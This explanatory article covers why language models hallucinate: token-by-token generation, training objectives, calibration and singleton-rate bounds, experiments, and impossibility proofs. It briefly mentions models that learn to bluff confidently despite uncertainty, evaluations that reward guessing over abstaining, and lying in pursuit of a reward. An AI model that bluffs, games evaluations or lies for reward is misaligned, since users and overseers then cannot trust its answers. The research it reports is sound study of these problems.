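# Why language models hallucinate: training incentives, calibration, and the limits of factual recall

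## What is a hallucination, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

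In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. PGGB has at least one established meaning, the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool described in *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024). None of the chatbots said that it did not know or asked which field the question came from.

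### Producing text one token at a time

Before a model can process a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai and colleagues consider the model badly suited to counting the letters in a word because it works on tokens, not letters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. A selection step then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the selection step picks a marker for the end of the answer.

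The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor depends on the words before it, including those the model has just produced. Once "Polynomial Gaussian" is in the text, it counts as context like any other, and "Gradient" becomes a reasonable continuation. An invention can therefore grow more specific and more coherent without any new information.

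This method predates today's chatbots. Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, notes that n-gram models, which use counts of short word sequences, also assign probabilities to text and generate it by sampling the next word. Large language models compute these probabilities differently.

A model's next token can be picked in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Some methods remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the top tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. Course slides from the University of Washington illustrate the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy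 decoding continues it with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling with "known for its stunning architecture", and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", which is presumably an exaggerated case.

A further setting, the temperature T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If s(w) is the model's raw score for token w, then

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w′ in the vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

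None of these settings depends on whether the output is true. Suppose a model has to complete "The bridge opened in", the correct year is 1932, and, for simplicity, each year is a single token. At T = 1, the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 1931, 0.3 to 1932 and 0.1 to 1913, so sampling produces a wrong year seven times in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the answer more consistent but more often wrong. Greedy decoding produces 1931 every time.

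*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) describes a hallucination as a case where a model gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one. This description fits greedy decoding but is too narrow for sampling, where a false answer with probability 0.3 still comes out about three times in ten. When a question has many possible false answers, as a birthday has 364, the true answer can be the most probable one and the model can still give a false answer most of the time.

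The loop that generates text has no step for looking up facts, and the model has no list of facts to check a sentence against before outputting it. The model does have parametric knowledge, which means facts held in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than facts that a user supplies in the prompt or a search tool finds. These facts shape the probabilities, which is why the answers are right as often as they are. But the same process produces both right and wrong answers, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, accordingly treats false output as a natural result of how such models work.

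Developers can add an outside check such as web search, which places the documents it finds in the chatbot's prompt. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) accept in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that this substantially reduces hallucinations, because it changes the text the model works from. The model still generates its answer through the same loop, so it can misread a document or produce what its weights favour even where the document differs.

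### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

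This penalty depends only on which token the text contained, so a false sentence in the training data counts exactly as much as a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article on the research that later appeared in Nature, notes that the statements in the text carry no "true" or "false" labels. Inaccuracies and fiction go in along with everything else, as the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) observes, and training supplies no explicit mechanism for telling them apart from fact. (Cleaning the data would not be enough, since Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors would arise even from error-free text.)

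At the end of pretraining the developers have a base model. It continues text, and it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, depending on what usually follows such a question in the data. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient example because its developers published the stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the sizes for a version with about 7 billion weights. Pretraining covered 6 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage added 100 billion. A further stage extended the length of text that the model can take in to about 65,000 tokens. For the variant that writes out its reasoning before answering, post-training then had three steps:

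- Supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked examples. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in responses to prompts.
- Preference tuning on about 200,000 pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to its rival.
- Reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes answers of the rewarded kind more probable.

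*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes the same order for the conversational variant, but the order varies between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one experimental line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

All of these steps change the probabilities, and a reward for correct answers can shift them towards the truth. The model still produces one token after another, and because the scoring procedure exists only during training, nobody checks its answers when users ask questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that the later stages have reduced hallucinations considerably, and attribute part of what remains to tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

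### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, a definition adapted from OpenAI's. "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel" is not a hallucination because it is not plausible. A dragon story written at a user's request and a clearly labeled guess are not hallucinations either, because the model does not present them as fact. Liu and colleagues warn graders against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true".

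Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it then came to cover any detail that the source document did not support, even a true one. Many researchers still use it for contradicting a supplied document. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. This error is unfaithfulness to a source, and anyone can find it by comparing the two texts.

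An answer can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a document which claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris, its answer is true but contradicts the source. They call this an "intrinsic" hallucination, while a definition based on truth would not count it as a hallucination at all. Their example of an "extrinsic" hallucination is a model describing the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The PGGB answers are also extrinsic hallucinations.

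Copying a common misconception is a separate problem. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, a model that repeats it has learned its training data well. Bang and colleagues make a similar point about outdated facts. A model whose data ended in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, which was correct at the time. Errors like these tend to stay the same when the question is repeated, while invented answers tend to vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave a model identical instructions several times, asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it named the right protein variant on some attempts and a wrong one on others. The 2025 preprint of the Nature paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that an open model gave three different wrong dates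 when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it.

Repeating the question is therefore a useful but imperfect test for invented answers, since greedy decoding would return the same invention each time. Ordinary grading compares answers with a key, so it marks copied myths, outdated facts and inventions all as wrong, and published error rates generally combine them.

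To deceive deliberately, a system must in some sense hold the true answer and give a false one because the falsehood serves an end. Farquhar and colleagues list lying in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism, and nothing about the PGGB answers requires that explanation. Bluffing is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues set aside as "incentive errors" the cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Kalai and colleagues count confident wrong guesses as hallucinations whatever their cause. So does the definition above, because it depends only on the statement and whether it is true.

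Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an outside cause, which a program without senses cannot have. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false details without intent to deceive, and NIST also uses that term. Other papers, including *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, argue that "confabulation" also assumes too much about what happens inside a model. "Hallucination" remains the usual word.

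### Calibration, abstention and four measures

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to statements and how often those statements turn out to be true. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain each day. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the same holds for every other figure. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right. That probability may be implicit in the model's token probabilities or written in its output ("I am 70% sure"), and the two may differ.

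A calibrated forecaster can still know very little. If it rains on 30% of days, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A calibrated model can also produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every answer wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

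Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. A model's response to a question with a single right answer can therefore be right, wrong or an abstention. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong on a 100-question test, and abstains on the other 20. Four measures describe the result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
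| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |

The first three always add up to 100%. The wrong-when-not-right rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a false answer to them instead of abstaining.

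OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate, while some leaderboards use it to mean the wrong-when-not-right rate. The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model takes the same test and gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong, with 1 abstention. Its error rate is 9%, compared with 30% for the first model, but its wrong-when-not-right rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, compared with 60% for the first. The second model gives users far fewer false answers, but it almost never abstains when it can't answer correctly. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

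## Why does learning to predict text lead to false statements?

A model trained on text with no false statements can still learn to produce them. Kalai and colleagues prove this for pretraining by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of recognising them. Recognition is in a sense the easier task, and statisticians have studied its failures for decades. A program can fail at it because it has too little data, because there is no pattern to learn, or because its design suits the problem badly. The proof shows that the same problems lead a model to generate false statements.

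The errors come from fitting the model's probabilities to those of a body of text. Writing one token at a time makes no difference to the argument, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. As OpenAI notes in the 2025 preprint, human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### The "Is it valid?" task

Kalai and colleagues split the plausible statements a model might produce, excluding gibberish, into a valid set V and an error set E. "I don't know" belongs in V. Let p(x) be the probability that the source of the training text produces statement x, and p̂(x) the probability that the model produces it. They assume an ideal source that never produces an error. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of p̂(x) over all statements in E.

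The proof uses an imaginary test in which half the examples are valid statements drawn from the source and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The task is to label each example "valid" or "error". A language model can do this with a rule that labels x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Here |E| is the number of statements in E, so 1/|E| is the probability each false statement would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over E. The share of test examples that this rule mislabels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

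Theorem 1 connects the two error rates:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the probabilities that the model and the source assign to T.

The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it labels valid. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So the statements above the threshold add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

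Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the classifier rejects. Let B be the set of all statements below the threshold. Because the source produces only valid statements and supplies half the test, these mistakes make up p(B)/2 of the test, and doubling that gives p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Very little of this can go to valid statements, at most |V|/|E|, because B contains at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to false statements. Adding the results for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

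The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of ten people equally often, always in the same format, and a model has learned five of them. It knows only the names of the other five people. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 10 valid statements and 3,640 false ones. A model that fits the source as well as it can gives 10% to each birthday it has learned and spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the 1,825 possible birthday statements about the other five people. Each of those statements gets 1/3,650, just under the threshold of 1/3,640, so the classifier rejects five true statements and err_iiv is 25%. The model and the source both give a total of 50% to the statements the model rates above the threshold, so δ is zero. By Theorem 1, the error rate is at least 50% − 0.3%, or 49.7%, and the actual rate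 is 49.9%.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

This model could avoid nearly all of its errors by talking only about the five people whose birthdays it has learned. Pretraining discourages that. The penalty of −log p for each token adds up, over a whole statement, to −log p̂(x), and the average penalty is the cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

Here E means the average over statements x drawn from the source. Suppose a cautious model gives 99% of its probability to the five birthdays it has learned and 1% to all the statements about the other people. It makes far fewer errors, but half the source's text is about those other people, and the model receives a heavy penalty each time one of their birthdays comes up.

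| Model | Error rate | Bound from Theorem 1 | δ | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the source as well as it can | 49.9% | 49.7% | 0 | 5.25 |
| Cautious | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.49 | 6.87 |
| Gives all 3,650 statements equal probability | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0 | 8.20 |

Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the average penalty as s changes is p̂(T) − p(T), and the size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum. For the cautious model the slope is 0.49, so lowering s reduces the penalty and moves probability from the birthdays it has learned to guesses. Minimising cross-entropy therefore makes the cautious model produce more false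 statements.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling and that the average runs over fresh text from the source. A model that only replayed its training examples would have a low penalty on them and would never produce an error. But its penalty on new text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to anything it has not seen, and −log 0 is infinite.

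δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the model with the source at a single threshold, whereas the calibrated weather forecaster has to be right at every probability level. The last row of the table shows how little a δ of zero requires, since that model has learned nothing at all. There is some evidence that base models are well calibrated in a related sense. In the preprint, OpenAI reprints a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Choosing among four options is a long way from generating free text, though, so the chart supports the argument only indirectly.

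Theorem 1 allows a model to make no errors if δ is large enough, so it does not show that hallucination is unavoidable.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem also doesn't explain why err_iiv would be large. The clearest reason is that some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the training text never mentions the birthday, a model can only guess.

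How often this happens depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training data never contained. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but it can be estimated by the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one example is removed at random from the training set, its fact is missing from the remaining examples only if it appeared once, so the probability of this equals the singleton rate. The probability that a new example's fact is missing from the full training set is almost the same. For a million examples, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues quote in the supplement to the Nature paper.

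The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If a set of ten birthday statements has five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people, the singleton rate is 20%, although half the people in the set appear only once.

Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on hallucination. In its setting, every question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all the other questions. The source text contains N pairs of questions and responses, and each response is either the correct answer or an abstention. Whatever the learning method, with at least 99% probability,

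err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies). The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".

The answer to a question that the training data never answered cannot have influenced training, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were picked after training ended. The trained classifier is therefore wrong, on average, on half of the test examples about such questions. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles this bound, so the language model's error rate is at least about the missing mass.

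For birthdays, |E| is 364, so the term 2/364 subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the finite-sample term, (35 + 110.5)/10,000, subtracts about 1.5 points more, and the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million examples, the finite-sample term is 11.8 points and the bound is about 8% minus δ. With 100,000, the term is larger than the singleton rate, so the bound is negative and rules nothing out. The bound weakens because the proof's generous safety margins are wide when N is small, so it doesn't show that models trained on less text hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues leave out these corrections when they write that a 20% singleton rate should lead to hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts.

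They also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. Their supplement describes an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and the same 20% singleton rate, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. A model that fits such text learns how often people abstain on a given question, but the text contains no information about whether the model itself has the answer.

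The idea goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about someone called Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a program made up whole sentences of this kind, almost all of them would be false. Kalai and Vempala argue that if half of such sentences appeared exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it generates.

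Their original bound, again with 99% probability, was

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It covered neither questions nor abstentions. Its finite-sample term is much smaller than the later one, at 0.7 points for a million documents, but the term with the 300 requires an enormous number of falsehoods for every fact. Lunches satisfy this easily. Birthdays do not, because 300/364 is 82%, so the original bound has no content for a singleton rate of 20%. The later theorem covers birthdays as well.

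### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough to control completely. A "monofact" is a fact that appears once. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study, which PNAS published in February 2026.

The main experiment used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied how many copies of each fact the source contained, using a distribution in which a few facts have very many copies, which let them set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each trained model then generated 10,000 lists, and any list outside the full set of true facts counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose roughly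 linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% when no fact appeared only once to about 50% when every fact did.

The slope is one half, where the simplest reading of the theory would suggest one. The two are compatible because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. A bigram model also predicts each item from only the previous one, so it can attach one film's year to another film's director even when both facts appear many times in its training data. Some of the hallucinations probably came from this rather than from missing facts. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

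They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. In training sets of 5,000 examples, they gave extra weight to 312, about 6%, by adding one to the count of every pair of neighbouring items in them. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases and worked best where the singleton rate was high. The effect disappeared when they extended the change to all the examples, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. The −δ term in the theory predicts the reduction, because a model that is overconfident about some facts it has seen generates fewer statements it has not seen.

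Results for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, were more mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older transformers on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. With T5-small, which processes its input with one network and generates text with another, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages helped neither type of model. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, so the 8–10% reduction is probably more relevant to them. Accuracy on direct questions stopped improving after the late repetition, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may include the repeated facts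 where they do not belong.

### Poor models and false text

A model can also fail on facts that do follow a pattern. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it. But the model receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which group most of the letters together. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, the different results come from the models and not the data.

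Theorem 1 covers such cases as well. Take every classifier that a given type of model could produce, with any weights and any threshold, and call the lowest error rate among them opt. Then err is at least 2·opt − |V|/|E| − δ, however much training data there is. For questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

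where C is the number of choices. They apply it to the trigram model, a standard method of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Consider the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. A trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases. No threshold can separate the right endings from the wrong ones, so opt is 1/2, and with two choices the error rate is at least 1/2. A model with a longer context can tell the sentences apart, but for models that work by counting word sequences, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the context.

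The preprint lists other causes. Some questions have an answer that no feasible computation can find, such as the content of an encrypted message without the key. Others are unlike anything in the training data. For instance, a model that has often seen the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may still get an unusual variant wrong, although the preprint focuses on the possibility that the question itself is rare.

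Liu and colleagues object to treating hallucination mainly as a calibration problem, arguing that better calibration will not correct a model's internal picture of the world if that picture is wrong. This is compatible with the mathematics, since a wrong picture raises err_iiv and therefore the bound. But researchers cannot tell from a high err_iiv which part of the picture is wrong or how to repair it. That requires studying the model itself.

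False statements in the training text are the most familiar explanation, but the theorems exclude them by design. The singleton rate doesn't predict the errors they cause, since a model can copy a popular myth from thousands of pages, and such a myth has a singleton rate of zero. OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

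### How well the assumptions hold

Most of the theorems' simplifying assumptions make errors less likely, so relaxing them should raise the error rate. One assumption is that the training data is clean. Another is that the training text contains question-and-answer pairs with the same mix of questions that users ask. Real users ask questions unlike those in the text, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors as a result.

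Theorem 3 also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, which is reasonable for dates in a fixed format but unrealistic for almost everything else. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact has several wordings. Measurement is the larger difficulty, because "Born on 4 March" and "her birthday is March 4th" have to count as the same fact in both the singleton rate and the sum of the model's probabilities. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over facts, and they concede that measuring it may be intractable outside artificial data.

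Their framework also defines a fact as any statement that the source can produce, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination. This hardly matters for birthdays, since the dates counted as hallucinations really are false, but it matters more when a model works out something new and correct.

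The argument depends most on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that a rule can settle, such as 17 < 252,395, and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Many facts fall between those that follow no pattern and those that a rule can settle. If a person eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn the habit and guess well.

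Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study this middle ground in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They assume a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For every false statement a model generates from the frontier, it also generates, on average, between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true ones. If every statement has a 50% chance of being true, that average is one discovery per hallucination.

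To test this, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On materials held out from the same database, a higher share led to more correct formulas but also more wrong ones. Only exact matches counted as correct, so some "wrong" formulas may describe materials that meet the requirements. In a further experiment on newer materials, they trained on part of the data three or five times instead of once. Calibration then worsened as the share of once-seen combinations rose, and the number of discoveries no longer increased. Patterns therefore weaken the link between unseen facts and false statements by letting a model get some of its guesses right, but they don't remove it.

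Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why even a corpus covering much of the web could contain many facts only once. Developers work to remove duplicates, and in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share of the items appears once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings are one likely source of such facts. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, as Das and Srivastava note, and the 20% in the birthday example is only an illustration.

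Invented citations are the hardest case for the singleton explanation. They are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with made-up cases. Yet authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a typical paper is listed on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' references. The singleton rate should therefore be low except for very recent publications, and the bound gives little reason to expect invented citations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The relevant fact may also be the link between a paper and the claim a user wants to support, which can appear once or never in the training data even if the paper's title appears fifty times.

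Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model's weights must store much more than titles. If they are right, letting a model check a database of publications while it generates an answer should help, even if everything in the database was also in the model's training data.

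## Must every language model hallucinate?

A language model that never hallucinates is easy to build. OpenAI's preprint describes one that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" in response to anything else. Such a model fits the training text very badly, so δ is large and Theorem 1 does not require it to make errors. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

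Other researchers make much broader claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) states that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible", combining arguments about computability, limited data, test scoring and creative sampling. The theorems behind such claims define an error in several ways, but none rules out the database with a calculator, as long as "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

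### Errors that no program can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known impossibility proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a "ground truth" as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. In their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input, however many correct examples it has trained on.

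The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put every model in some family in its own row of a table, with a separate row for each stage of its training, and every possible input in its own column. Then choose a ground truth that contradicts the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

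| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The construction makes every model wrong at least once. It also works for an infinite family of models if a program can list its members, and Xu and colleagues argue that all existing models belong to such a family. In a variation, the ground truth on the nth input contradicts all of the first n models, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

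The argument's weakness is that the last row depends on the rows above it. For any such family, there is some ground truth that every model in it gets wrong, but that ground truth need not resemble the facts people ask about. Xu and colleagues also prove that if a program can list a set of possible ground truths, some model can learn any one of them perfectly from a finite number of examples.

There are real problems that no program can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that a model which always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Here nobody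 has chosen the ground truth to contradict the model, but the argument still requires the model to answer every question, whereas a model that may abstain can answer the easy cases and decline the rest.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their theorem about individual models does not apply to models that can consult a database or search engine, because the theorem assumes a model learns about the ground truth only from training examples.

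Their experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models, including two versions of GPT-4, to list every seven-letter string made from "a" and "b", and all five failed. But the full list has only 128 strings, and a program of a few lines can print it, so the failures came from the models and not from any limit on computation.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

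A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still make errors very rarely. Suppose input number 1 comes up with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, number 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every input from number 21 onwards gives a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) build their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the negative result and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute that ground truth, since such a program would be a model without errors. They then prove that, for any ground truth, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small with enough training data.

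The proof uses a "rote memorizer", a program that stores every question and answer in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise outputs an empty string. As the training data grows, it lacks a smaller and smaller share of the questions users ask.

The result requires every training answer to be acceptable, and the training questions to be independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions. It also requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, while Olmo 3's pretraining covered about 6 × 10¹² tokens. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better in the worst case. They don't think real models need this much data, because real language has regularities that their proof ignores.

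They count an empty string as an error unless it is an acceptable answer. But an empty string is not a plausible falsehood, so the memorizer never hallucinates in the usual sense, however little data it has. It is essentially OpenAI's database without the calculator. More data only lets it answer more questions.

Both theorems are correct, but the one about probability is more relevant to users. It shows that the limits of computability do not force a high error rate, though it leaves open whether a practical model can reach a low one while answering most questions.

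*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that probabilistic arguments of this kind assume the training data represents the world where people will use the model. This criticism is fair, because Suzuki and colleagues explicitly ignore changes in the correct answers over time, and even a perfect database goes out of date if nobody updates it. The open-world paper also argues that errors are inescapable because a finite past cannot guarantee correct answers in an infinite future. But a model can avoid many such errors by giving the date of its information or abstaining.

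### Saying something new

Even if calibration forces base models to make errors, Das and Srivastava show that giving it up is not enough to remove the errors when a model still generates new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements absent from its training data. A model that only repeats its training data has an innovation rate of zero.

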